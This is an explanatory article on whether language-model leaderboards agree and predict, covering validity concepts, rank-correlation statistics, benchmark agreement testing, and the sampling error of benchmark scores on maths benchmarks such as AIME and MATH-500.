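# Do language-model leaderboards agree, and do they predict? Ranking consistency and predictive validity across benchmarks

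## What does a language-model leaderboard claim, and when is the claim sound?

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a great deal of text and produces text in reply to text. People mostly rely on benchmarks to choose between models or to judge how fast the field is moving. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, called items, and a rule for scoring the answers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition: a dataset plus a scoring metric. A leaderboard is a published ordering of models by their scores on one or more benchmarks.

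When a mathematics leaderboard places model X above model Y, it shows that X got more of these particular questions right when somebody ran the test. Readers usually infer more than that, concluding that X is better at mathematics or will do better on the problems they care about. Psychologists worked out how to check inferences like these decades before there were language models to rank, and most of the vocabulary below comes from them.

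### From items to a ranking

On most mathematics benchmarks, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, and a model's overall score is the average, called its accuracy. Here is an invented benchmark with six items and four models.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 2 |
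| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17% | 4 |

Converting scores to ranks discards the size of the gaps between models. A leads B by 17 points and C leads D by 33, but each lead counts as one place. Items 1 and 6 don't affect the ranking, because every model got item 1 right and item 6 wrong. Deleting them would change three of the four scores but none of the ranks. B's lead over C also depends on the mix of items. C solved item 5, which B missed, and adding two more items that C solves and B misses would put C ahead, even though neither model had changed.

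People tend to overlook how much the scoring rule matters. The code for the UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026* evaluation, which uses problems from an American school contest, strips the typesetting from a model's answer, compares the number with the key, and reports accuracy with a standard error (an estimate of how far chance alone could shift the score). MathArena, the mathematics testing platform described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), averages repeated attempts within each problem and then averages across problems. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) reports "Pass@10" on the same contest, which gives credit if any of ten attempts succeeds. A results table would label all three numbers "AIME", but by the definition above they come from different benchmarks, which may not rank models in the same order.

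### The mathematics benchmarks that recur

Studies of rankings keep returning to the same few sets of problems. The easiest is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built from about 8,500 grade-school word problems. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should manage all of them. Roughly 7,500 are for training models; the test portion has 1,319 items by the count of Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Omni-MATH*. One of the examples that Cobbe and colleagues print goes like this: Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six, three people drink three cans each, two drink four, and one drinks five. How many are left? The answer is 14. The printed solution adds a stray 3 to the total and arrives at 11, so under that key a model that answered correctly would lose the point.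 (Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contain errors that break them. That is a small share, until the best models are only a few points from a perfect score.)

MATH-500 is harder. It is a subset of MATH, which has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a representative sample across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. It has 500 problems because Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), who wanted more training data for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into their training set and tested on the rest.

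Some benchmarks take their problems directly from American school contests. The AMC 10 and AMC 12 are qualifying rounds for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME. The AMC23 benchmark draws on the 2023 qualifying rounds, and the version used in *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 40 items. AIME supplies 30 items a year, from two papers of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. One AIME item is therefore worth 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for a MATH-500 item. MATH also took many of its problems from past AMC and AIME papers, so when these benchmarks agree about models, the agreement is partly between tests that share a source.

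OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH include harder problems, but each name can refer to different sets of problems. *OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) has 8,476 problems, of which 2,334 are physics, three quarters are in Chinese and more than half include images. About two thirds are at the level of the Chinese college entrance exam, not of an olympiad. Researchers who test text-only models in English usually use a small subset, which has 675 problems by Gao and colleagues' count and 674 according to *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps* (2026), which then sampled 125 from each of four subjects. Omni-MATH has 4,428 olympiad-style problems in more than 33 subfields. The answers come in so many forms that Gao and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, judge whether each one matched the key. They also released a subset that simple rules can grade. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps* left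 out the Omni-MATH problems that need a figure or have a family of solutions, so two papers that both report "Omni-MATH" may well have scored different items.

Current models have nearly solved several of these. Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 reached 97% on AIME 2026, and they concluded that the contest no longer helps to tell the strongest models apart, though it is still useful for smaller ones. In April 2026, Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 98.13% and two models tied for second with 96.88%. That gap is less than half the value of one problem in a year's contest, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new releases. *MathArena* (2025) had already listed GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated. It is harder to tell whether OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are, because the top scores in the papers that introduced them, 17.97% and 60.54%, belong to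 models from 2024 or before and don't show what current models can do.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near the highest score observed and statistics can't reliably separate them. They compared the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance would produce, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of their 60 benchmarks. On a saturated benchmark, nearly every item is like item 1 in the invented table, at least for the leading models.

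### What a reader might take a ranking to mean

Suppose model A ranks above model B on this year's AIME. A reader might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that A would also score higher on another thirty problems of the same kind, that A is better at mathematical reasoning, or that A will do better at some other task.

Whether a model would win again on similar problems is a question of reliability, meaning how far a ranking repeats when someone repeats the measurement with other items, runs or prompts of the same kind. For example, MathArena's maintainers build a new edition of the ArXivMath benchmark from recent research papers almost every month. In the August 2026 edition, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 86.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.5%. In September, Gemini scored 87.7% and Opus 82.1%, so the two swapped second and third place. The other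 three models in the published comparison kept their places, with GPT-6.1 Sol first, Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth and DeepSeek V4.1 fifth.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, names two sources of this kind of variation in human testing: the particular question, which may be confusingly worded, and the circumstances, such as a tired participant. Models don't get tired, but failed requests to a provider's servers can affect their scores in a similar way. Using more test items reduces the effect of both, provided that the errors don't all shift the score in the same direction.

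The claim that a model is a better mathematical reasoner is different, because nobody can observe mathematical reasoning directly. Psychologists call such a quantity a construct, and they use "validity" to mean how far a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Kearns traces the modern approach to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, which separated the test from the construct it is meant to measure. Because a construct can't be observed, the evidence has to come from how different measurements relate to one another.

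Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this into a two-part test in 1959. Measures of the same ability should agree with one another, which is convergent validity. They should also agree more than measures of different abilities do, which is discriminant validity. Kearns gives the example of MATH and FrontierMath, a much harder set written by experts. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if MATH scores track scores on a geography quiz just as closely, the agreement shows only a general ability to do well on benchmarks and doesn't justify calling that ability mathematical.

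Evidence tends to address either convergent or discriminant validity, not both at once. Dekoninck and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between scores on ArXivMath and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath across 28 models (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). That is strong convergence, although models with similar scores can still swap places, and it doesn't show discriminant validity, which requires that tests of different abilities give different results. BrokenArXiv offers a hint about that. In this benchmark, the same team asks models to prove false statements and gives credit to those that notice or admit they are stuck. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon came second of five on ArXivMath and last of five on BrokenArXiv. Such a disagreement is desirable if solving problems and declining to bluff are separate abilities, but one model's drop in rank is weak evidence.

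Campbell and Fiske also worried that two tests can agree because they share a method. Multiple-choice tests of algebra and history, for example, may both reward skill at eliminating bad options. They proposed measuring every trait by every method and laying out the correlations in a grid, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Desai and colleagues point out that AI benchmarks don't fill such a grid, because nobody designed them as a set. There is also no benchmark that everyone accepts as the standard. When two "reasoning" benchmarks disagree, one may be bad, or both may be sound measures of different things called "reasoning".

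Predictive validity is the degree to which a ranking predicts the order of models on later or unseen tasks. For example, a ranking by final answers in mathematics contests might be used to predict which models write better proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues published both kinds of score for seven models, with the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad as the proof test. The two rankings agree on the order of 18 of the 21 pairs of models, and on which models are best and worst. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 3.5 points above GPT-5.4 on final answers and about 21 points below it on proofs. Some of the mismatch may be due to chance, because the olympiad has only six problems, and Dekoninck and colleagues warn against using contests this small to compare models.

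Language-model researchers don't all use the same vocabulary. Xu and colleagues, for example, use "validity" to mean the consistency of rankings across datasets, which is roughly the convergent part of validity alone. They use "predictive power" to mean forecasting a model's performance on unseen items from a limited set of questions, which is a narrower goal than forecasting how models will rank on a different task.

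### Reliable and still wrong

A ranking that doesn't repeat is a poor measure of anything, but a ranking can repeat perfectly and still mislead. Suppose a benchmark is advertised as a test of mathematical reasoning but gives credit only for correct final answers placed in a box. Three models differ in how often they solve the problem and how often they box the answer, and each model omits the box equally often on right and wrong answers.

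| Model | Solves, old items | Remembers the box | Score, old items | Solves, new items | Score, new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 60% | 54% | 80% | 48% |
| Q | 80% | 80% | 64% | 70% | 56% |
| R | 70% | 100% | 70% | 60% | 60% |

The leaderboard ranks the models R, Q, P on both the old and the new items, so it is highly reliable. But the correct order by number of problems solved is P, Q, R.

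MathArena's maintainers had a milder version of this problem. On one benchmark, they had limited models to 20 tool calls per problem, including code runs, and several open models kept reaching the limit. When they raised it to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%, while closed models' scores changed less. Repeating the test under the old limit would presumably have produced the same low score. By their own account, the maintainers had been measuring whether models could solve the problems within 20 calls.

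Whether that is a defect depends on the conclusion drawn from the ranking. A company whose software rejects any answer outside a box might find that the R, Q, P ranking predicts very well which model will serve it best. The same scores can be invalid as a measure of reasoning and have good predictive validity for that company, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark "valid" without saying for what.

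In the invented table, scores also fall without changing the ranking, a distinction that reports of falling scores often miss. The three models scored 6, 8 and 10 points lower on the new items, so the old scores overestimated every model's accuracy on them but still gave the right order. The same thing happened on ArXivMath between September and October 2026. All five models scored lower, by amounts ranging from 1.1 points for GPT-6.1 Sol to 18.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but their order didn't change. Kimi kept its place because it had started almost 19 points ahead of the model below it. With a narrower lead, such uneven drops would have changed the order, and uneven drops should be expected when the old items were in some models' training data but not others'.

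## How is agreement between two rankings measured?

The five models on ArXivMath kept their order from September to October, so nobody needed a statistic to compare the two rankings. Usually some models change places. Then it matters how many moved, how far, and whether they were near the top, and the common statistics weigh these things differently. Take five invented models that finish like this on two benchmarks:

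| Model | Rank on benchmark 1 | Rank on benchmark 2 | Places moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

### Counting pairs

Five models make ten pairs. The benchmarks order eight of them the same way and disagree about A–B and D–E, so they agree on 80% of pairs. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) calls this share decision accuracy. The decision is which collection of text to train a large model on. A developer trains small models on different collections and chooses the collection that produces the better small model, hoping it will also produce the better large one. Decision accuracy is the fraction of such choices that turn out to be correct.

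Kendall's τ (tau), which the statistician Maurice Kendall published in 1938, uses the same count. It is the number of pairs ordered alike minus the number ordered oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs, here (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If no models tie, τ = 2 × accuracy − 1, so the two statistics carry the same information. But an accuracy of 80% sounds better than a τ of 0.6, and it's easy to forget that coin flips would get 50%. Dekoninck and colleagues' final-answer and proof rankings agreed on 18 of 21 pairs, which is an accuracy of 86%, or a τ of 0.71.

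Neither statistic depends on where in the ranking a reversal happens. Swapping A and B lowers τ by 0.2, and so does swapping D and E, although only the first swap matters to a reader looking for the best model.

Ties need a correction, because without one, two identical rankings that contain ties would have a τ below 1. Short benchmarks produce many ties. Thirty AIME problems, for example, allow only 31 different scores for a single attempt. Suppose A and B had tied on benchmark 2. Eight pairs would still agree, one would disagree, and the tied pair would do neither. The corrected form, τ-b, divides the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs by √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)), where N is the number of pairs and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied on each benchmark. Here τ-b is 7 / √(10 × 9), or 0.74.

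Decision accuracy, as Heineman and colleagues define it, counts a tie on only one benchmark as a miss, so it would stay at 80% and the conversion formula would no longer hold. τ-b rose from 0.6 to 0.74 because benchmark 2 no longer separated A and B, so higher agreement doesn't always come from better benchmarks.

### Measuring how far models move

Spearman's ρ (rho) is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on rank numbers instead of scores. Without ties it reduces to

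ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n³ − n),

where n is the number of models. Four models moved one place each, so the sum is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The same two rankings therefore have a τ of 0.6 and a ρ of 0.8, and a τ from one paper can't be set beside a ρ from another as if they were on one scale.

Because ρ squares the differences, one large drop in rank lowers it more than several small ones. Suppose A had dropped to third on benchmark 2, with B and C each moving up a place and D and E staying put. That also reverses two pairs, so τ is still 0.6, but the squared differences now add up to 6 and ρ falls to 0.7.

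Mean rank distance is the average number of places a model moves between the two rankings, ignoring direction. It is 0.8 in both cases. It is the easiest of these measures to picture, but its meaning depends on the number of models. Unrelated rankings differ by an average of 1.6 places for five models and nearly 17 for fifty, so an average shift of 1.6 places would mean no agreement among five models but excellent agreement among fifty.

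Kendall's W condenses many rankings into one number. Add up each model's ranks, see how widely the totals spread around their mean, and divide by the spread that identical rankings would give. In the first example the totals are 3, 3, 6, 9 and 9. Their squared distances from the mean of 6 add up to 36, the maximum is 40, and W is 0.9. W runs from 0 to 1, but for two unrelated rankings it comes out around 0.5, not 0. (With m rankings, the average ρ over all pairs of rankings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is the safer number to quote when m is small.)

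W can also be high when two of the benchmarks match poorly. If a third benchmark ranks the five models 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, W across all three is 0.84, while ρ is 0.9 between benchmarks 1 and 3 but only 0.6 between benchmarks 2 and 3.

### Looking only at the top

Someone who wants a shortlist may not care about the order of the bottom half. Top-k overlap counts how many models appear in the first k places of both rankings. A and B fill the first two places on both benchmarks, so the top-2 overlap is perfect, even though a different model ranks first on each. The top-4 overlap is three out of four, which is the lowest possible value because any two sets of four models drawn from five share at least three.

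| Statistic | Two swaps (2 1 3 5 4) | A drops to third (3 1 2 4 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Kendall's τ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Kendall's W | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Mean rank distance | 0.8 places | 0.8 places |
| Same winner | no | no |
| Top-2 overlap | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Two pairs of rankings can have the same top-five overlap but very different correlations. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on machine-translated versions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test written in English, and on tests written in the local language. For Danish citizenship questions, τ-b was 0.82 and the two rankings shared three of their top five models. For questions about Swedish people and events, the overlap was again three of five, but τ-b was only 0.51. Judged by overlap alone, the translations would seem to have worked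 equally well. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reranked models on random halves of its test and reports both the average top-ten τ, 0.89, and how often the leading model stayed first, 94% of the time. The second figure helps readers who want to know which model is best.

Several statistics together give a fuller picture of agreement than any one. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of how well models forecast the effects of changes at a company, compares the ranking of 12 models on the benchmark with their ranking on real changes. ρ was 0.92, the two rankings put 89% of pairs in the same order (a τ of roughly 0.78), the same five models led both, and most models' positions differed by at most one place. Ranking models by price matched the order on real changes for 67% of pairs. The LMArena leaderboard, which is built from people's votes between pairs of answers, matched it for 60% of pairs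 among the 11 models it lists, a τ of 0.2. The benchmark's ρ of 0.92 was rather fragile, since leaving out two changes at US banks lowered it to 0.73.

All of these statistics use only ranks, so they ignore the gaps between scores. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) illustrates the problem with 21 language models used as judges of other models' answers. Their scores fell within 13.5 points of each other on MT-Bench but spread over 60.4 points on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and nineteenth on JudgeBench. When 21 models share 13.5 points, an error of a point or two can move a model several places. Part of the drop may therefore come from error, though part may be real because the benchmarks require different things of the judges. Pearson's correlation keeps the gaps because it uses the scores themselves, but a few very weak models can dominate the result.

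### Benchmark agreement testing

People who build a new benchmark often defend it by showing that it ranks models much as an established one does. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, named this practice benchmark agreement testing and examined how much its results depend on choices that authors rarely explain. The paper covers over 50 benchmarks according to its original abstract, or over 40 according to the abstract of the revised version, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*. The results they used go up to January 2024, and most of the benchmarks they name test knowledge, common sense or conversation, though GSM8K tests mathematics. The exact correlations are therefore old, but the faults they found are in the method and don't depend on the year.

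Measured agreement depends partly on the choice of reference, the established benchmark with which the new one is compared. AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, agreed well with Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name) but only moderately with MT-Bench, although Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench are generally thought to measure similar things. An author who used only one of them as the reference could have reported good or moderate agreement in good faith, depending on which one they chose.

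The number of models matters at least as much. Perlitz and colleagues found that τ between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models they included. Coefficients are also coarse when there are few models. Desai and colleagues checked their testing set-up by comparing their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large evaluation project, and found a mean ρ of 0.74 over ten benchmarks. But only three models appeared in both datasets, and with three models and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

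Agreement also depends on which models are included. Perlitz and colleagues compared randomly drawn sets of models with sets of neighbours in the ranking, such as the models ranked third to seventh. Benchmarks agreed less on neighbours, and the difference was largest for small sets. When they split the models into tiers, the average τ was just under 0.5 in the bottom tier, below 0.2 in the middle and around 0.3 at the top. They add that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models, which are the ones most readers look up.

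Researchers also have to define "high" agreement. Sun and colleagues, in a 2023 study that Perlitz and colleagues discuss, required a τ of 0.7, while Liu and colleagues in 2021 applied one threshold to both rank correlations and score correlations. A single threshold can't be right for both, because the scales differ. If the scores on two benchmarks follow a bivariate normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a τ of about 0.59, and a τ of 0.7 to a Pearson correlation of about 0.89. A benchmark could therefore pass or fail a fixed threshold solely because of which measure is used. Perlitz and colleagues found a steady gap of this kind in their data, though the two measures otherwise moved together.

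Their recommended procedure deals with each of these choices:

1. Combine all suitable benchmarks into one reference by averaging each model's win rate, the share of other models that it beats. In the five-model example, A beats four of four rivals on benchmark 1 and three of four on benchmark 2, for a mean of 87.5%. B gets the same, so the combined reference ties them.
2. Use at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range of sizes, designs and training methods.
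3. Report agreement at several levels of detail, for example among 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.
4. Judge the result against how well other benchmarks agree with the same reference, using a Z-score: the number of standard deviations by which the new benchmark's agreement lies above or below the average.

As an example of the last step, suppose existing benchmarks' agreement with the reference averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A new benchmark at 0.65 is then half a standard deviation above average. If the average were 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.05, 0.65 would be three standard deviations below average.

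Perlitz and colleagues report that results varied less when they used a combined reference or chose more models at random, and least when they did both. They put the procedure into a software package, BenchBench, and a leaderboard that ranks benchmarks by how well they agree with the rest.

This seems clearly better than picking one reference and six models, but the Z-score measures conformity. If the existing benchmarks all share a flaw, a new one without it will get a low score, and a benchmark meant to test something new should get a low score too. Perlitz and colleagues acknowledge the second case and say that other evidence, such as careful construction by experts, may be worth more there. They also point out that the procedure can't show whether agreement is low because the benchmarks measure different things or because one of them is too noisy to produce consistent rankings.

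### Why a wide range of models raises agreement

The lower agreement among neighbours follows from counting pairs. Suppose two benchmarks both rank five new-generation models above five old ones, but disagree within each generation as in the first example, with two swaps among five models. Then 4 of the 45 pairs are reversed, so decision accuracy is 91%, τ is 0.82 and ρ is 0.95. With the same benchmarks and scores, the figures for the top five models alone are 80%, 0.6 and 0.8.

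Of the 45 pairs, 25 compare a new model with an old one, and these are easy pairs that both benchmarks order correctly. If the benchmarks' orders within each generation were unrelated, decision accuracy would still average 78%, with an average τ of 0.56 and ρ of 0.76. A paper could report that ρ as a fairly strong correlation, even though it would be useless to anyone choosing between two new models.

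Real leaderboards show a similar pattern. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the mean ρ between benchmarks was 0.79, and no pair was negatively correlated. But release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor the scores shared. Zhu advises comparing models from the same release window, as a buyer choosing among current models would. Differences in model size can also raise correlations between benchmarks. Zhu reports that Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks on an older leaderboard, which fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that size predicts.

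Thellmann and colleagues tested 29 models ranging from under 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 70 billion or more, so the rankings were likely to agree from the start. They therefore asked whether a model's score on the translated test helped predict its score on the native one after accounting for its size and how well it read the language. For the Danish citizenship test, with a τ-b of 0.82, the translated score explained less than an additional 1% of the variation. For a set of Swedish entrance and licensing exams, with a τ-b of 0.89, it explained almost 13% more. This difference would have been hard to predict from the two τ-b values. A small addition doesn't prove that the tests have little in common, since size and reading skill may already account for most of what they share, but it does show that the high τ-b was weak evidence that they have much in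 common.

A comparison across a wide range of models is sometimes more useful than a narrow one. A company deciding whether a cheap small model can replace a large one needs to know how well the rankings agree across a wide range of ability. Among closely matched models, chance errors in the scores also reverse the order of more pairs, so low agreement there doesn't show that the benchmarks measure different abilities. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.21 between accuracy on 79 chess puzzles and estimated capability among 20 models of similar ability. The narrow range and chance errors may both have lowered this figure. Papers would do well to report both the wide and narrow figures, with the range of models behind each.

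### Few models, and many relatives

With only five models, two unrelated benchmarks can agree closely by chance. Of the 120 ways to order five models, 14 reverse two pairs or fewer relative to a given ranking, so unrelated benchmarks would reach a τ of 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) notes that with N models, the p-value from an exact two-sided test can't be lower than 2/N!, where N! is the number of possible orders. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the rankings were unrelated. For four models, the lowest possible p-value is about 8%, even if the rankings match perfectly.

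With more models, researchers usually describe the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw models at random from their list, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new list is as long as the original, with some models repeated and others left out. They recompute the correlation, repeat the whole process thousands of times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), one score for forecasting in simulated worlds had a ρ of 0.80 with a general capability index across 24 models, and the interval ran from 0.60 to 0.89, which is wide for that many models. The interval covers only the uncertainty due to the choice of models, because the bootstrap keeps the test questions fixed.

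The ordinary bootstrap treats every model as independent evidence, but many models are related. Developers release a model in several sizes, or fine-tune one base model (train it further) in different ways, and the results tend to share strengths and weaknesses. They are similar enough that *PhyloLM* (2024), using methods from population genetics, could recover known families such as Llama and Qwen by comparing the text that models produce. A leaderboard can also list the same model more than once, at different reasoning settings. Zhu's 96 entries came from 89 distinct models.

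Suppose we add a near-copy of each model in the five-model example, and each copy ranks just behind its original on both benchmarks. τ rises slightly, from 0.60 to 0.64, because the benchmarks agree on the order of every original and its copy. The copies add no new information about whether the benchmarks agree, but the ordinary bootstrap treats the ten entries as independent models and gives an interval roughly 30% narrower than five models would justify.

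A cluster bootstrap corrects this by drawing whole families at random, with replacement, and including every member of each. Copies then enter and leave together, so the correlation varies more from one draw to the next and the interval widens to about what the five originals would have given. Desai and colleagues computed their intervals this way, with 53 models in 31 families. If models in the same family behave almost identically, such a dataset provides closer to 31 models' worth of evidence than 53.

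How much the interval widens depends on how similar the related models are. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) measured this kind of widening, though for groups of test material rather than families of models. Its 1,200 comparisons between research proposals fall into 200 groups of six that share the same background literature. Drawing whole groups made the intervals for the models' estimated abilities 11% to 27% wider. The models still ranked in the same order in all 10,000 draws, so wider intervals need not change the ranking when the gaps between models are large.

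Thellmann and colleagues used a cruder check that is easier to interpret. They left out each of 17 model families in turn and reran the analysis. For the Swedish exams, the translated test remained a useful predictor whichever family they removed. For the Danish citizenship test, the result lost statistical significance when they removed the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models.

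## How much do rankings move by chance?

A bootstrap over models or families does not account for the chance in each model's score. An AIME score depends partly on which fifteen problems are on the exam, and a model that chooses its words partly at random can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next.

### The error in one score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from a huge, hypothetical pool of similar items. A model's true score is the accuracy it would have on the whole pool. Anyone who reads an AIME score as evidence of ability in contest mathematics generally makes a similar assumption.

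Suppose a model would solve a share p of the pool. Its score on one randomly drawn item is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that score (its average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n, so the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points on 30 items, 2.2 on 500, and 1.4 on GSM8K's 1,319. Halving it takes four times as many items. About 95% of draws fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, so a model that would solve half the question pool could score anywhere from 32% to 68% on the 30 items in one year's AIME.

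The error shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, falling to 4.0 points at 95% accuracy on 30 items. But the formula gives an error of zero for a perfect score, which is wrong, so it's unreliable for short tests on which the best models score close to 100%.

It also assumes that the items are independent. MGSM, for example, has 250 grade-school problems in several languages, and a model that misunderstands a problem in one language will often miss it in others. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, it tripled. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) found that models' results are correlated across items, partly because some items are similar in meaning.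 Accounting for these correlations can change the order of models on major benchmarks, presumably because near-duplicates then count for less.

### Comparing two models item by item

If two models took separate draws of items, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 3.2 points for two models near 50% on 500 items. Models on a leaderboard usually take the same items, however, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Subtracting one model's result from the other's on each item removes most of that shared luck. Miller's formula for the paired comparison is

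SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across items. Here are two invented pairs of models on 100 items. In each pair, A scores 60% and B scores 50%.

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | SE of the gap | Gap ÷ SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models | 48 | 12 | 2 | 38 | 3.6 points | 2.8 |
| Unrelated models | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 7.0 points | 1.4 |

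If two models are equally good, their scores will differ by more than 1.96 standard errors only about 5% of the time. A's lead is therefore convincing in the first pair but not in the second. Readers can't tell which pair they are looking at if a leaderboard shows only 60% and 50%.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of a single score. Miller's formula gives the same result when r is 0.5. A reader can therefore estimate the standard error of a gap from the accuracy and the number of items alone. For two models near 50% with one attempt per item, a lead has to reach about 18 points on AIME (six problems) or 4.4 points on MATH-500 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

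The rule is only approximate, and Wang notes that one error bar per model can't be right for every comparison. A small gap may be enough to distinguish two closely related models, while distinguishing either from an unrelated model may take a larger one.

### Random answers, settings and machines

The standard error above combines two kinds of luck: which items were drawn, and how the model's random choices turned out on them. If x is a model's chance of solving a particular item, and it makes K attempts at each, the variance of its score is

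(variance of x across items + average of x(1 − x) / K) / n.

Wang calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise. In one of Miller's examples, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the first part 1/12 and the second 1/6 for a single attempt. For a 30-item test, those values give the following errors.

| Attempts per item | Spread when rerunning the same 30 items | Standard error as a measure of the whole pool |
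|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| No limit | 0 | 5.3 |

Ten attempts bring most of the benefit. After 64, the score hardly changes between reruns, but it could still be ten points from what the model would get on the whole pool, and only new items can reduce that gap.

Averaging attempts helps more when comparing two models, because pairing already removes much of the noise from the choice of questions. Wang found that prediction noise usually makes up most of the remaining noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models that score near 50% needs a gap of about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

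Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured run-to-run variation directly in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC23 and MATH-500, changing only the seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices. They describe the standard deviation across runs as 5 to 15 points. The upper figure can't be right for AIME if answers to different questions are independent, because the standard deviation on a 30-question test is then at most 9.1 points. It may be the difference between the best and worst runs. In their later comparison of about thirty models, most standard deviations were between 3 and 8 points on AIME 2024, with ten runs per model, and below 2 on MATH-500.

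Variation between runs is enough to reorder models. DeepScaleR, a further-trained version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged 37.0% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the original. The standard deviations across runs were 6.6 and 4.8 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a single run of each model would put them in the wrong order about 15% of the time. Open-RS1, another model trained from the same original, averaged 28.9%, so single runs would put it and the original in the wrong order close to half the time. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks as small as AIME 2024.

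Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, moved some models' average accuracy by up to 15 points. Running the same test on five computer clusters produced differences of up to 8 points on AIME for one model and 6 for another. The hardware effect is probably smaller than those differences suggest, because with ten runs per cluster and a standard deviation of about 6 points, the averages from five identical clusters would still typically differ by 4 or 5 points from highest to lowest. Switching between two testing programs left one model's score unchanged and moved another's by 4.5 points, but with three runs each, that could also be chance.

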